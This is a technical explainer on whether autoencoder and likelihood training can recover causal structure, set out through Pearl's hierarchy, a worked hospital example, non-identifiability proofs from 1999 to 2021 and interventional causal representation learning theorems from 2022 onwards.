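# Does training by reconstruction identify causal structure, and does training on interventions?

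## What reconstruction, intervention and identifiability mean

Many machine learning systems learn by reconstruction. Engineers give the system data, such as images or passages of text, and train it to rebuild that data or to assign high probability to data of that kind. This needs no human labels, so it works on almost any data that people can collect. But it may not teach the system what causes what. A model can reproduce every statistical pattern in a hospital's records and still be wrong about what would happen if the hospital gave everyone a certain drug. A similar worry arises in interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers there now use reconstruction to describe what happens inside a network, and they want those descriptions to identify causes. The main alternative is to train on interventions, that is, on records of what changed when someone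 altered something.

### Rebuilding data and matching its distribution

The plainest reconstruction system is the autoencoder, a pair of functions that are usually both neural networks. The encoder f turns an input x into a code z = f(x), which is a list of numbers. The decoder g turns the code back into a rebuilt input. Training, as Bank, Koenigstein and Giryes (2020), in *Autoencoders*, define it, searches for the pair that minimises the expected distance between the input and its rebuilt version, averaged over the distribution of the data. With the usual squared distance, the loss is

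E ‖x − g(f(x))‖²

Copying the input would bring the reconstruction loss to zero and teach the network nothing, so designers restrict the code. They either make it much shorter than the input or push most of its entries towards zero. The second approach gives the sparse autoencoder, a common tool for describing what happens inside language models. Neither restriction specifies what the code should mean, and the reconstruction loss depends only on the rebuilt input. Bank and colleagues point out that even a code of a single number can fail to summarise anything, because if the two networks are powerful enough, the encoder can assign each training example an index and the decoder can look the example up.

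Generative training aims more broadly to match the whole distribution of the data. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (Kingma and Welling, 2019) treats the data as samples from an unknown process with distribution p\*(x), and adjusts the parameters θ of a model distribution p_θ(x) until it is close to p\*(x). The usual criterion is maximum likelihood, which selects the parameters that give the observed data the highest average log-probability. This amounts to minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when they agree. Language models trained to predict the next word use the same criterion.

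The two kinds of training are close relatives. Suppose the decoder's output marks the centre of a bell curve with fixed variance σ², and the true input is a draw from that curve. The negative log-probability of the input is then the squared error divided by 2σ², plus a constant. So whoever minimises squared error is also maximising a likelihood, as an appendix to *VJEPA* (2026), a paper on predictive world models, works out for its own loss. The variational autoencoder joins the two ideas openly. Chen (2026), in *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations*, writes its objective as

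E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

where q(z | x) is the encoder's distribution over codes for a given input and p(z) is a simple distribution fixed in advance. The first term rewards reconstruction, and the second keeps the codes near the fixed distribution, so that a code drawn from it at random decodes into something sensible. Together they form a lower bound on the log-likelihood of the data.

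The code z in such a model is a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that supposedly generated the data. In the example in the *Tutorial on Variational Autoencoders* (2016), the model first selects a digit and then draws it, and anyone who sees only the drawing has to infer which digit was selected. "Latent variable" can mean either a real quantity in the world or a coordinate in a code that a network has learned. Kingma and Welling express a hope that connects the two meanings. They write that studying how data arise "naturally expresses causal relations of the world", and causal relations carry over to new places better than correlations do. For example, an account of how earthquakes happen applies in Chile as well as in California.

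### Seeing, doing and imagining

Testing that hope requires a precise definition of cause. The standard one is the structural causal model, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) defines it as having four parts: background variables U, whose values are set outside the model; the variables V of interest; for each variable in V, a function that computes its value from its direct causes and from background variables; and a probability distribution over U. The functions run in one direction, so if rain sets the value of mud, changing the mud does not change the rain.

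An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the function that normally sets X with the constant x. Every other function stays the same, and those that take X as an input now use the new value. Observing that X = x changes none of the functions and only restricts the analysis to cases where X took that value without intervention.

Bareinboim and colleagues use one imaginary hospital to illustrate all three levels of what they call Pearl's hierarchy. A quarter of its patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Most of the resistant patients also have high blood pressure, and nobody else does. Doctors usually prescribe a drug to patients with high blood pressure and usually withhold it from the rest. Among patients who take the drug, all the resistant ones survive and all the others die. Without the drug, 70 percent of the resistant patients and 30 percent of the others survive.

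The first level is association, or seeing. In the records, 74 percent of patients who took the drug survived, compared with 32 percent of those who did not. Anyone who had only these records would think the drug was a great success.

The second level, intervention or doing, concerns what would happen if a health official gave the drug to everyone or to no one. Survival would be 25 percent under do(drug) and 40 percent under do(no drug), so on average the drug lowers survival. The records are misleading because doctors gave the drug mainly to people who were likely to live anyway. The 74 percent is the share of resistant people among those treated.

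The third level, the counterfactual, concerns what would have happened in a case that has already gone some other way. Of the patients who went without the drug and died, about 2 percent would have lived had they taken it, since nearly all of them lacked the resistance. Of those who went without it and survived, only about 11 percent would have survived the drug, so the doctors were choosing well even though a blanket policy would be a disaster. No experiment could check either figure directly, because nobody can treat a patient again from the same starting point. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) distinguishes counterfactual questions, which are about the past, from questions about interventions, which are typically about the future.

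*The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning* (Pearl, 2019) places any system that only optimises some property of observed data on the first level, however sophisticated the property. This includes systems trained with an autoencoder loss or by maximum likelihood, as long as the data were collected without intervening. A model fitted to records of experiments is different because interventions have already shaped its data.

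### What more data can fix

A researcher can fail to answer a causal question for two different reasons. The first is too little data. If the hospital has treated only a dozen patients, the survival rate among them might be 60 percent or 90 percent by luck, and the solution is to wait for more patients. Pearl calls the quantity sought the estimand and the number computed from the data the estimate. In this case, only the estimate is poor.

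Now suppose the hospital has records for millions of patients, but they show only whether each patient took the drug and whether they survived. The survival rates of 74 and 32 percent fit the true model, but they fit equally well a model in which patients take the drug at random and it more than doubles their chance of surviving. The two models imply opposite advice about the drug, and more records would not help distinguish them because both generate the same data. Models that cannot be distinguished using the available evidence and assumptions form an equivalence class. A question is identifiable when every model in the class implies the same answer, so that ideal, unlimited data of that kind would settle it. A question can be identifiable even when the class is large.

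Identifiability therefore depends on the kind of data and on the assumptions, and adding either can make an unanswerable question answerable. Suppose the blood pressure column is restored, and we assume that once blood pressure is known, nothing else affects both who gets the drug and who lives. A formula Pearl gives then applies. It takes the survival rate among treated patients in each blood pressure group and weights it by that group's share of all patients. In the imaginary hospital, all treated patients with high blood pressure survive, as do about 1.6 percent of the other treated patients. Weighting these rates by 24 and 76 percent gives 25 percent, the correct answer to the question about do(drug), without an experiment. The result depends heavily on the assumption, though, and in Pearl's own three-variable example the data can neither confirm nor refute it.

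Learned codes raise the same issue. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) give a simple case in *Position*, a paper urging interpretability researchers to state their claims in causal terms. If the code of any trained autoencoder is scrambled with an invertible function, and the decoder is changed to unscramble it first, the reconstructed inputs and the loss stay exactly the same. So if one version has one coordinate for speech and another for music, a version that mixes speech and music in both coordinates can have the same loss. Some ambiguity is harmless. When a method determines the coordinates except for their order and scale, each coordinate still represents a single thing, and researchers say that the method identifies the latent variables "up to permutation and rescaling". Proofs published between 1999 and 2021 address how much ambiguity remains when a model is only fitted to observed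 data.

The class can also shrink when the investigator does something new. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up will never reveal the difference, but holding a magnet near them will reveal it at once.

### Causes in the world and causes in a network

"Causal structure" can mean the structure of the world that produced the data, such as whether the drug affects survival, or the structure of a network's own computation, such as which internal quantities cause its output. A network trained on the hospital's two-column records to forecast survival might contain a mechanism that raises the forecast whenever the record shows the drug. That mechanism would be a cause of the network's output, so an accurate explanation of the network should mention it, even though it doesn't correspond to any benefit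 of the drug in the world.

The internal quantities in question are mostly activations. A network processes its input in layers, and an activation is the vector of numbers it computes at one layer. A language model has one vector at each layer for each position in the text. Each layer computes its activation from the previous one, starting from the input: a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾).

Researchers intervene on activations in three main ways. Ablation removes part of an activation, typically by setting it to zero, to see whether the behaviour survives without it. Patching replaces part of an activation with the value it took on a different input. The Stanford AI Lab explains this with a network that adds three numbers, where researchers suspect that one internal unit holds the sum of the first two. They run the network on 1, 3, 5 and on 4, 5, 6, then repeat the first run with that unit's value from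 the second. If the unit holds the partial sum, its value is now 9 instead of 4, and the network should output 14 instead of 9. Steering adds a chosen direction v to the activation a with strength α, giving a + αv, to see whether behaviour shifts as α grows. A researcher might steer a chatbot towards politeness or towards refusing harmful requests.

All three are do-operations in Pearl's sense, and a researcher with access to the network can perform them at will, thousands of times. By contrast, Bareinboim and colleagues describe the ability to observe and experiment on a phenomenon as "modest at best" in many practical settings, and in medicine or economics many of the experiments would be unethical or ruinous. A network even permits something close to the counterfactual that the hospital could never check, since the researcher can run the same input again with one activation changed and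 everything outside the network held fixed. Joshi and colleagues caution that an edit can also change how the rest of the network processes what it receives, and that a counterfactual claim has to specify what stays fixed. They also warn that a successful patch shows only that changing some component is enough to change the behaviour. Changing other components might work equally well, so the patch does not establish that the researcher has found *the* mechanism.

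A network is hard to explain even though researchers can experiment on it freely. The Stanford AI Lab points out that a network is a closed, deterministic system, and that its designers can learn from the code exactly how every pair of components is causally related. But this complete account is an enormous quantity of arithmetic, and it does not answer questions such as whether the network treats all groups of people fairly. Researchers want a much shorter description in human terms that still gets the causes right.

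### Codes that make sense and codes that do something

That wish involves two requirements, and a code can meet one without the other. A code has semantic structure if its parts match human concepts, for example if one coordinate tracks whether a word is a noun. It has causal structure if changing a part produces the effect that the description predicts. Researchers test for semantic structure by comparing codes with labels or human judgements, and for causal structure by changing a part and observing the effect.

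BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, seems to make little use of parts of speech, even though they can be read from its activations. Joshi and colleagues recount that a simple classifier can do this with more than 97 percent accuracy, though classifiers of similar capacity also scored well on random labels with no linguistic content, so some of that accuracy may reflect memorisation by the classifier. When Yanai Elazar and colleagues removed the information that such a classifier relies on, BERT predicted words almost as well as before.

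Conversely, a steering direction can have a predictable effect without having a clear meaning. It may reliably make a chatbot more polite while mixing politeness with several other concepts, or while pushing the network into states it would never reach by itself. A change in the output doesn't establish much by itself, because almost any large enough edit to an activation will change something. The edit counts as evidence about causal structure only if the researcher states beforehand which change to expect.

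## 1999 to 2021: proofs that fitting observed data leaves the causes undetermined

Fitting observed data can leave open which measured variables cause which. It can also leave open what the underlying variables are, because a learned code can blend the real factors behind the data and still rebuild every example. Statisticians had known simple cases of both problems for decades. The proofs of 1999 to 2021 showed how general these problems are and that they also apply to neural networks.

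### Two models with the same data

Take two measurements, X and Y. In the forward model, X causes Y:

X ~ N(0, 1),  Y = 0.8X + 0.6E

Here N(0, 1) is the standard bell curve, also called the normal or Gaussian distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. E is independent noise with the same distribution. In the reverse model, Y causes X:

Y ~ N(0, 1),  X = 0.8Y + 0.6E′

In the forward model, Y has variance 0.8² + 0.6² = 1 and covariance 0.8 with X. The reverse model gives the same variances and covariance. Means, variances and covariances determine a joint normal distribution, so the two models assign the same probability to every data set.

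Suppose someone sets X to 2. In the forward model, Y becomes 1.6 + 0.6E, with a mean of 1.6. In the reverse model, the intervention replaces the equation for X, and the equation for Y doesn't include X, so the mean of Y stays at 0. But someone who only *observes* that X = 2 should expect Y to be 1.6 on average in both models. A system that has learned the joint distribution perfectly will therefore predict the mean of Y correctly when X is observed to be 2. Whether that prediction is also correct when X is set to 2 depends on the direction of causation, which the training data do not reveal.

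The usual ways of comparing models cannot distinguish the two directions. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) point out in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* that both directions have equal likelihoods, equal regression coefficients and equal shares of variance explained (64 percent in this example). A hidden Z could also cause both measurements, with X = 0.894Z + 0.447E₁ and Y = 0.894Z + 0.447E₂. The covariance is again 0.8, but now setting either measurement has no effect on the other.

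The difficulty extends beyond normal distributions. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for every structural causal model, another model produces exactly the same observational data but predicts a different result for some intervention. If any variable in the true model influences another, such a model is easy to build. A single hidden background variable sets all the observed ones, so they keep their joint distribution although none of them affects any other.

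If no variable influences another in the true model, the rival model must contain an influence that doesn't show in the records. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example with two fair coins, U₁ and U₂, that each take the value 0 or 1. In the true model, U₁ decides whether a patient gets a treatment and U₂ decides whether the patient recovers, so treatment and recovery are independent and the treatment has no effect. In the rival model, a patient gets the treatment when the coins match. Patients recover if U₁ = 1, or if they are treated while U₁ = 0 and U₂ = 1. The
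second case never occurs without intervention, because patients whose coins differ aren't treated. All four combinations of treatment and recovery still have a probability of one quarter, so the records look the same. But if a doctor treats everyone, three quarters of patients recover in the rival model, compared with half in the true one.

### Larger networks have the same problem

*The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) proved that even a neural network large enough to approximate any function is not guaranteed to learn the right causal model from observational data. The paper defines a neural causal model as a structural causal model whose functions are neural networks and whose background variables are random numbers between 0 and 1. It shows that, for variables with finitely many values, every structural causal model has a neural counterpart with the same observational,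 interventional and counterfactual distributions, so some setting of the network's weights gives the right model.

Training on observational data gives no reason to expect that setting. For almost every true model, other settings also fit the observational distribution perfectly but give different answers about interventions. ("Almost every" means that a true model picked at random from a smooth distribution has probability zero of being an exception.) A more expressive network can represent the true model, but it can also represent more of the wrong models that fit the same data.

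Outside knowledge does help. Xia and colleagues supply it as a causal diagram, which has an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects and a special link between variables that share hidden causes. They restrict the network to models that respect the diagram and train it twice to fit the data, once pushing the effect of interest as high as possible and once as low as possible. The data and the diagram together determine the effect exactly when the two versions give the same answer.

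Xia and colleagues tested the method in simulations on eight diagrams, four with an identifiable effect and four without, and the results supported it. In one of the diagrams without an identifiable effect, called the bow, a treatment affects an outcome and a hidden cause affects both. The imaginary hospital is in this situation when its blood pressure column is missing. If a diagram has no hidden common causes, every effect in it is identifiable. Someone who knew that X comes before Y, and that nothing hidden affects both, could get the figure of 1.6 directly from the records.

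### Codes that blend the real factors

So far the variables have been given. Autoencoders usually work on raw data such as images or sound, where the relevant variables are hidden and the autoencoder has to learn a code that represents them.

Suppose a program draws discs using two independent factors with standard normal distributions, size z₁ and brightness z₂. An autoencoder could recover exactly these two. It could also use a version of them turned by 45 degrees:

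u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2,  u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

The new coordinates are also independent and standard normal. Two independent standard normal variables form a circular cloud of points, and a circular cloud looks the same after a turn. As with any invertible scrambling of a code, the decoder can compensate, here with z₁ = (u₁ − u₂)/√2 and z₂ = (u₁ + u₂)/√2, and the reconstruction loss does not change. Neither does the fit between the codes and the fixed distribution that a variational autoencoder tries to match. (The KL term keeps its value too, provided the encoder can turn its output distributions along with the code.)

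The difference appears when someone changes one coordinate. Raising u₁ by 1 while holding u₂ fixed raises both z₁ and z₂ by 1/√2, or about 0.71. A researcher who assumed that u₁ controlled size would find that raising it makes discs both larger and brighter.

Psychologists and statisticians have long known this problem in factor analysis as factor rotation. It is also another form of the arrow problem. The forward model builds its data from two independent sources, X and E, and the reverse model builds the same data from Y and E′. Substituting one set of equations into the other gives Y = 0.8X + 0.6E and E′ = 0.6X − 0.8E. Apart from a change of sign, this is a rotation of about 37 degrees. Choosing between the arrows therefore means choosing between two rotations of the same circular cloud.

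If the sources are not normally distributed, the cloud of data points is not circular, so rotating it usually produces a detectable change. Independent component analysis (ICA), a method for recovering sources from their mixtures, uses this fact. It recovers the sources up to order and scale if the mixing is linear and at most one source is normal. But a camera does not mix size and brightness linearly, so the result needed to be extended to nonlinear mixing.

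In 1999 Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed that it does not extend. Hyvärinen, in *Publications*, an annotated list of papers, summarises their finding: without temporal structure in the data, the solution is "highly non-unique". The argument rests on a construction that Darmois published in 1952. For any two variables x₁ and x₂, define

g(x₁, x₂) = P(x₂′ ≤ x₂ | x₁)

where x₂′ stands for a fresh draw of the second variable among cases with the same x₁. If x₁ is a child's age and x₂ is height, then g is the child's height percentile for that age. Height depends on age, but the percentile doesn't, because at every age it is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Age and percentile are therefore two independent components that together reproduce the data. Height and "age percentile for that height" would do equally well. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls this an "absurd case", since by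 the test of independence alone any observed variable could count as one of the hidden sources.

One can get still more sets of independent components by first scrambling age and height into a new quantity and then applying the construction to that. A further adjustment gives the components any individual distributions one likes, so knowing that the real sources are non-normal doesn't help. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, add that the construction yields independent components even when the real sources depended on each other. Finding independent components is therefore very weak evidence that they are the real sources.

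### The theorem of Locatello and colleagues

By the late 2010s many researchers were training variational autoencoders to produce "disentangled" codes. The term has no single accepted definition, but the main idea is that changing one real factor should change one coordinate of the code. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can guarantee this from unlabelled data alone.

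Their theorem concerns two or more independent latent variables z with a probability density. It states that there are infinitely many invertible functions f such that f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, while every coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of z almost everywhere. The proof extends the rotation trick to latent variables of any shape, in four steps:

1. Replace each latent variable by its percentile, which makes it uniform between 0 and 1.
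2. Convert each percentile to the matching value on a standard bell curve.
3. Rotate the result with a matrix that has no zero entries, so that every new coordinate draws on every old one.
4. Undo the conversions of steps 2 and 1.

For example, with two uniform latent variables and a 45-degree turn, the point (0.50, 0.84) becomes (0, 0.99) on the bell curves and (0.70, 0.70) after the turn. Mapping back to the unit square gives (0.76, 0.76). The points still fill the square evenly, but each new coordinate mixes the two original ones.

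Suppose a method has found a perfectly disentangled code for z. A second world, whose real factors are f(z), would generate the same data, but the same code would be completely entangled relative to those factors. Because the method uses only the data, it can't be right in both worlds. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that this won't surprise readers who know the causality literature or the 1999 result. They consider their main new contribution to be showing that the rival factors can be written down explicitly. Their theorem covers only independent latent variables, but Gresele and colleagues note that when samples are unordered and independent, no fixed distribution over the latent variables is enough to identify them, whether or not it makes them independent.

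### Twelve thousand autoencoders

Because a theorem about all possible worlds does not rule out methods that happen to suit the actual one, Locatello and colleagues also ran a large experiment. They tested six methods at six strengths each. Each method adds a penalty or constraint to the variational autoencoder's loss to encourage disentanglement. The seven data sets contained simple images, such as cars, toys and flat shapes (in one case on patches of Munch's *The Scream*). The researchers repeated every combination with 50 random seeds, which fix the random choices in training, such as the network's starting weights. In total they trained more than 12,000 models, all with the same network architecture and ten latent dimensions. They knew the factors behind each image, so they could grade the codes with six published measures of disentanglement.

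The choice of method explained only 37 percent of the variation in scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 percent, and the remaining 41 percent was due to the random seed. A run with a poor penalty strength and a lucky seed often scored higher than one with a good penalty strength and an unlucky seed.

This would matter less if the successful runs could be recognised without labels. The team checked whether label-free quantities such as reconstruction error, the KL term and the full training objective tracked the disentanglement scores. They found some correlations but no clear pattern. Reconstruction error was therefore not a usable guide to which code had separated the factors, as one would expect from the rotation argument.

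They also tried to transfer good settings from labeled data sets to unlabeled ones. When they picked the best setting on one data set and retrained on the same data set with a new seed, the result matched or beat a randomly chosen model in 80.7 percent of trials, judged by the same measure. The figure fell to 59.3 percent on a different data set, and to 54.9 percent when the measure also differed, which is barely better than chance.

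The penalties mostly made the coordinates uncorrelated, as intended, when the encoder's output included its random noise. But researchers normally use the average output as the code, and for most of the methods the coordinates of that average became *more* dependent as the penalty grew. Codes with higher disentanglement scores also did not reliably let a classifier learn from fewer examples. A longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that which codes count as disentangled sometimes depends on the measure used.

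The images were toy-like, and the team fixed the six strengths for each method in advance, so some methods might have done better with other settings. Still, the experiment makes it hard to dismiss the theorem as a technicality that ordinary autoencoders avoid, though it doesn't prove that unsupervised disentanglement is hopeless in practice.

### An autoencoder built to estimate effects

Someone who only wants to know whether a drug works may not care if the code is rotated. The formula that weighted the hospital's blood pressure groups also gives the effect of a treatment t on an outcome y when a hidden variable z influences both, as an average over z:

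p(y | do(t)) = ∫ p(y | z, t) p(z) dz

Relabelling z with an invertible function leaves this average unchanged. The effect could therefore be identifiable even though the hidden variable is not.

The causal effect variational autoencoder (CEVAE), which Louizos and colleagues proposed in 2017, relies on this formula. It is meant for cases where the hidden confounder z affects other measurements x, called proxies. In the hospital example, resistance to the disease would be the confounder and blood pressure a proxy. The model learns to reconstruct the proxies, the treatment and the outcome from a latent code, with a decoder whose structure follows the assumed causal diagram. It then averages over the code as if the code were the confounder.

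Rissanen and Marttinen (2021), in *A Critical Look at the Consistency of Causal Estimation*, tested whether the autoencoder's estimates approach the true effect as data accumulate. They began with the easiest case, in which every relationship is linear, all variables are normally distributed and there are two proxies. For this case, they proved that a linear autoencoder with a one-dimensional code gives the correct effect if training reaches the best possible value of its objective. In their simulations, a much larger version with neural networks and ten latent dimensions also converged on the correct effect.

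A linear version with one spare latent dimension was less reliable. The preprint *A Critical Look at the Identifiability of Causal Effects* (2021) reports that training from a hand-picked starting point settled on a solution with the wrong effect. The estimated treatment coefficient was −0.26 instead of the true −0.62, yet the training objective had the same value as for a model with the correct effect. This rarely happened with random starting points, because variational autoencoders tend to leave spare dimensions unused.

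Other failures occurred without a special starting point. When all the variables were binary, the autoencoder's usual assumption of a normally distributed code was false, and its estimates never converged on the true effect. A formula derived for such data did converge, so the data contained enough information to recover the effect. In another test, Rissanen and Marttinen included each proxy twice. A code that lets the model reconstruct a proxy also lets it reconstruct the duplicate, so the duplicates doubled the reward for representing the proxies accurately. The code then copied the proxies instead of representing the confounder. For exact copies and a two-dimensional code, they proved that the training objective can grow without limit while the estimated effect converges on a wrong value.

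In this last failure, better reconstruction made the estimate less accurate. Halving the weight on the proxies corrected it, but lowering the weight further introduced new errors, and with a weight near zero the model behaved as if there were no confounder. Tests closer to real data gave similar results. Rissanen and Marttinen adapted a study of 747 premature infants by treating one of its 25 recorded characteristics as the hidden confounder and generating more data of the same kind. No weight gave consistently correct estimates. When the proxies were images of handwritten digits, the estimates had not settled after 500 passes through the data. A weight of 0.05 on the images gave almost exactly the right effect, while weights of 0.1 and 0.01 gave estimates that were slightly off.

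However, nobody would know to choose 0.05. Engineers usually tune such a number by checking predictions against held-out data, but held-out observational data doesn't show the true effect of an intervention. Rissanen and Marttinen studied only one model, and they could not be sure that the effect was identifiable in the infant data. The effect was identifiable in the linear and binary tests, so the method was at fault in those tests.

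### Assumptions that rule out the rivals

All these proofs show that a good fit to observed data does not guarantee that a method has found the causes. A method may still succeed because the world has some helpful structure and the method is suited to it. Locatello and colleagues make this point about their own theorem, and Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading theirs as a general impossibility result for causal inference. The important questions are which assumptions suffice to identify the causes and whether they are believable in a given case. By 2021 researchers knew of several assumptions that suffice without interventions.

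When relationships are linear, independence and non-normality together identify the causal direction. If X and E in the forward model are uniform instead of normal, subtracting 0.8X from Y leaves only E, which is independent of X. Subtracting 0.8Y from X leaves a remainder that is uncorrelated with Y but still depends on it. When Y is at its maximum, X and E must also be at theirs, so the remainder can take only one value, whereas at Y = 0 it can take many. The LiNGAM method uses this asymmetry to find the direction of the arrows among any number of variables. Hyvärinen and colleagues show that it requires independent noise terms and arrows that form no loops. Hidden common causes violate the independence, and if relationships can take any nonlinear form, the Darmois construction applies again.

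Auxiliary variables help identify the sources in the nonlinear case. An auxiliary variable is something recorded with each example, such as a class label or the place where it was collected, and the sources must be independent once its value is known. A blend of the sources that can't be detected under one set of conditions can then be detected under another. In the disc example, suppose size and brightness both have a variance of 1 in one batch of pictures, but the variance of size is 4 in a second batch. The coordinates rotated by 45 degrees are uncorrelated in the first batch but have a covariance of −1.5 in the second, so they can't be the independent sources. This method excludes every blend only if the sources' distributions vary enough between conditions.

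Change over time can play the same role. If the variances of the sources drift, as they do in brain recordings and financial series, successive stretches of data serve as the batches. If each source instead depends on its own past, the sources must also be independent across time, so that one source now is independent of another a second ago. An arbitrary blend of the sources would have to satisfy all of these conditions at once. Hyvärinen and Morioka published proofs for the two cases in 2016 and 2017. A recovered source may still be distorted by an unknown function, and in the simplest models with drifting variances only its square can be recovered.

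Another approach limits how the sources can mix. Hyvärinen and Pajunen did this in 1999 with a very strong restriction. Gresele and colleagues suggest a milder one, using the example of microphones recording several people in a room. The speakers presumably did not coordinate their positions, so their influences on the recording should not be finely tuned to one another. The corresponding mathematical condition is that small changes to different sources move the data in directions at right angles to each other. This condition excludes a large class of the known counterexamples, but they present it as evidence that the problems can be avoided, not as a complete proof of identifiability. Later work on sparse autoencoders relied on a different assumption, that only a few factors are active at a time.

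Weak supervision adds a little information about how examples are related, without labelling the factors. If someone marks which photographs show the same object, a coordinate for the object's identity must stay constant within each group, while a coordinate that mixes identity with lighting will change when the lighting does. Pairs of examples that differ in a single factor are more informative, because a disentangled code changes in only one coordinate between them and a mixed code changes in several. Such pairs resemble records of interventions, which became the basis of a series of identifiability theorems from 2022 onwards.

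## 2022 to 2025: theorems that recover causes from interventions

The true factors in the disc example are size z₁ and brightness z₂, but a code rotated by 45 degrees fits the pictures equally well. An intervention changes that. Suppose the programmer makes a second batch of pictures in which size stays at 0, its average value, while brightness varies as before.

In the true coordinates, the variance of z₁ falls from 1 to 0 and the variance of z₂ stays at 1. In the rotated coordinates, u₁ and u₂ both equal z₂/√2, so both variances fall to 0.5 and the two coordinates, previously uncorrelated, become perfectly correlated. Requiring the intervention to change only one coordinate therefore rules out the rotated code. It also rules out every other rotation except multiples of 90 degrees, which only swap the coordinates or flip their signs. After a rotation by an angle θ, the variances in the second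 batch are sin²θ and cos²θ, and one of them stays at 1 only if θ is a multiple of 90 degrees.

Both codes still rebuild every picture, so it takes the second batch and the one-coordinate requirement together to exclude the rotation.

Auxiliary variables can also exclude rotations, but they require factors that are independent within each batch, and real factors often influence each other. If the program drew larger discs brighter, fixing the size would also change the distribution of brightness. A factor's mechanism is the function that determines it from its direct causes. When factors influence each other, the independence requirement has to apply to these mechanisms, because an intervention replaces only its target's mechanism.

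### Five theorems

From 2022 onwards, several teams proved that this kind of requirement can recover latent variables that cause one another. Their theorems differ in how much of the causes' influence the interventions remove. A perfect intervention removes all influence of the target's usual causes, either by fixing the target at a constant, as do(X = x) does, or by drawing it from a new distribution that doesn't depend on them. A soft intervention changes the target's mechanism but may leave the causes some influence, for example by adding 1 to the value the target would have had.

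The papers also differ in the data they use. Brehmer, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Weakly Supervised Causal Representation Learning*, use pairs of samples that show the same case before and after a random intervention. Such pairs are often unavailable. For example, measuring a single cell's gene activity usually destroys the cell, as Zhang, Squires and colleagues point out in *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions* (2023). They and the other teams use unpaired batches, in which different cases appear under different conditions.

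Finally, the papers differ in what they assume about the mixing function, which turns the latent variables into data. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) assumes that it is a polynomial, an assumption Zhang and colleagues adopt. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) allows almost any smooth mixing that loses no information, but requires the latent variables to be normally distributed and linearly related. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) drops both restrictions but requires more interventions. None of the five papers requires the learner to know which latent variable an intervention changed.

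| Theorem | Data | Mixing | Interventions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brehmer and colleagues | Pairs, before and after | Smooth, invertible | Perfect, on one latent at a time, covering all of them | Latents up to order and individual rescaling; all arrows |
| Ahuja and colleagues | Unpaired | Polynomial | One do-intervention per latent | Latents up to order, shift and scale; no arrows |
| Zhang and colleagues | Unpaired | Polynomial | Soft, at least one per latent, with effects that linear blending cannot cancel | Which targets are upstream of which; with a further condition, the arrows |
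| Buchholz and colleagues | Unpaired, linear Gaussian latents | Smooth, invertible | At least one per latent | If perfect: latents up to order and scale, and all arrows. If soft: only which latents are upstream of which |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues, two latents | Unpaired | Smooth, invertible | One perfect intervention per latent, plus a batch without any | Latents up to order and individual rescaling; the arrow |
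| von Kügelgen and colleagues, any known number | Unpaired | Smooth, invertible | Two different perfect interventions per latent, in batches known to share a target | The same, for all arrows |

Brehmer and colleagues illustrate the remaining ambiguity about order and scale with a row of dominoes. One code numbers the dominoes from the front and records which are standing, while another numbers them from the back and records which have fallen. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that no further interventional data could remove this ambiguity. They also show that a measure of how strongly one variable influences another has the same value in every equivalent code.

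The result of Ahuja and colleagues is less causal than it looks, because it recovers the variables but not the arrows between them, and it does not require an intervention. They note that it also covers a batch made by filtering ordinary images, for example by keeping only those with one background colour. Filtering this way shows which coordinate is the background colour, but not what effect repainting the background would have.

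### Why the rival codes fail

Von Kügelgen and colleagues' argument for two latent variables shows how an intervention removes rivals without any assumption about the shape of the distributions. Let V₁ cause V₂, and let a rival code z = (z₁, z₂) reproduce all the batches, so that V₁ = ψ₁(z) for some function ψ₁. The density of the rival code is the density of the true variables multiplied by a factor for how much the change of coordinates stretches space. This factor is the same in every batch. Dividing the density in the batch with an intervention on V₁ by the density in the ordinary batch therefore cancels it, and also cancels the mechanism of V₂, which the intervention did not touch. If the rival code treats the intervention as a change to its own z₁, what remains is

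q̃₁(z₁) / q₁(z₁) = p̃₁(ψ₁(z)) / p₁(ψ₁(z))

where p₁ and p̃₁ are the densities of V₁ before and after the intervention, and q₁ and q̃₁ are those of z₁. The left side does not depend on z₂, so the right side can't either. Provided that the ratio p̃₁/p₁ always rises or always falls as V₁ increases, V₁ must be a function of z₁ alone. A similar step with the other intervention separates V₂.

A rival could also match the interventions to the wrong coordinates. For two variables, von Kügelgen and colleagues show that this works only if the mechanisms are finely tuned to one another, and they assume no such tuning. For more than two variables, they need the paired batches. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) proves that knowing which interventions share a target is equivalent to knowing all the targets up to relabelling. The version of the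 theorem with paired batches in effect assumes that the targets are known up to relabelling, even though the interventions are described as "unknown".

Brehmer and colleagues use the geometry of their before-and-after pairs. With n latent variables, describing a pair takes n numbers for the state before the intervention and one for the target's new value, so the pairs for each target lie on their own surface of n + 1 dimensions. A rival code has to map these surfaces onto one another. Because a perfect intervention sets the new value independently of the old state, each rival coordinate can depend on only one true variable.

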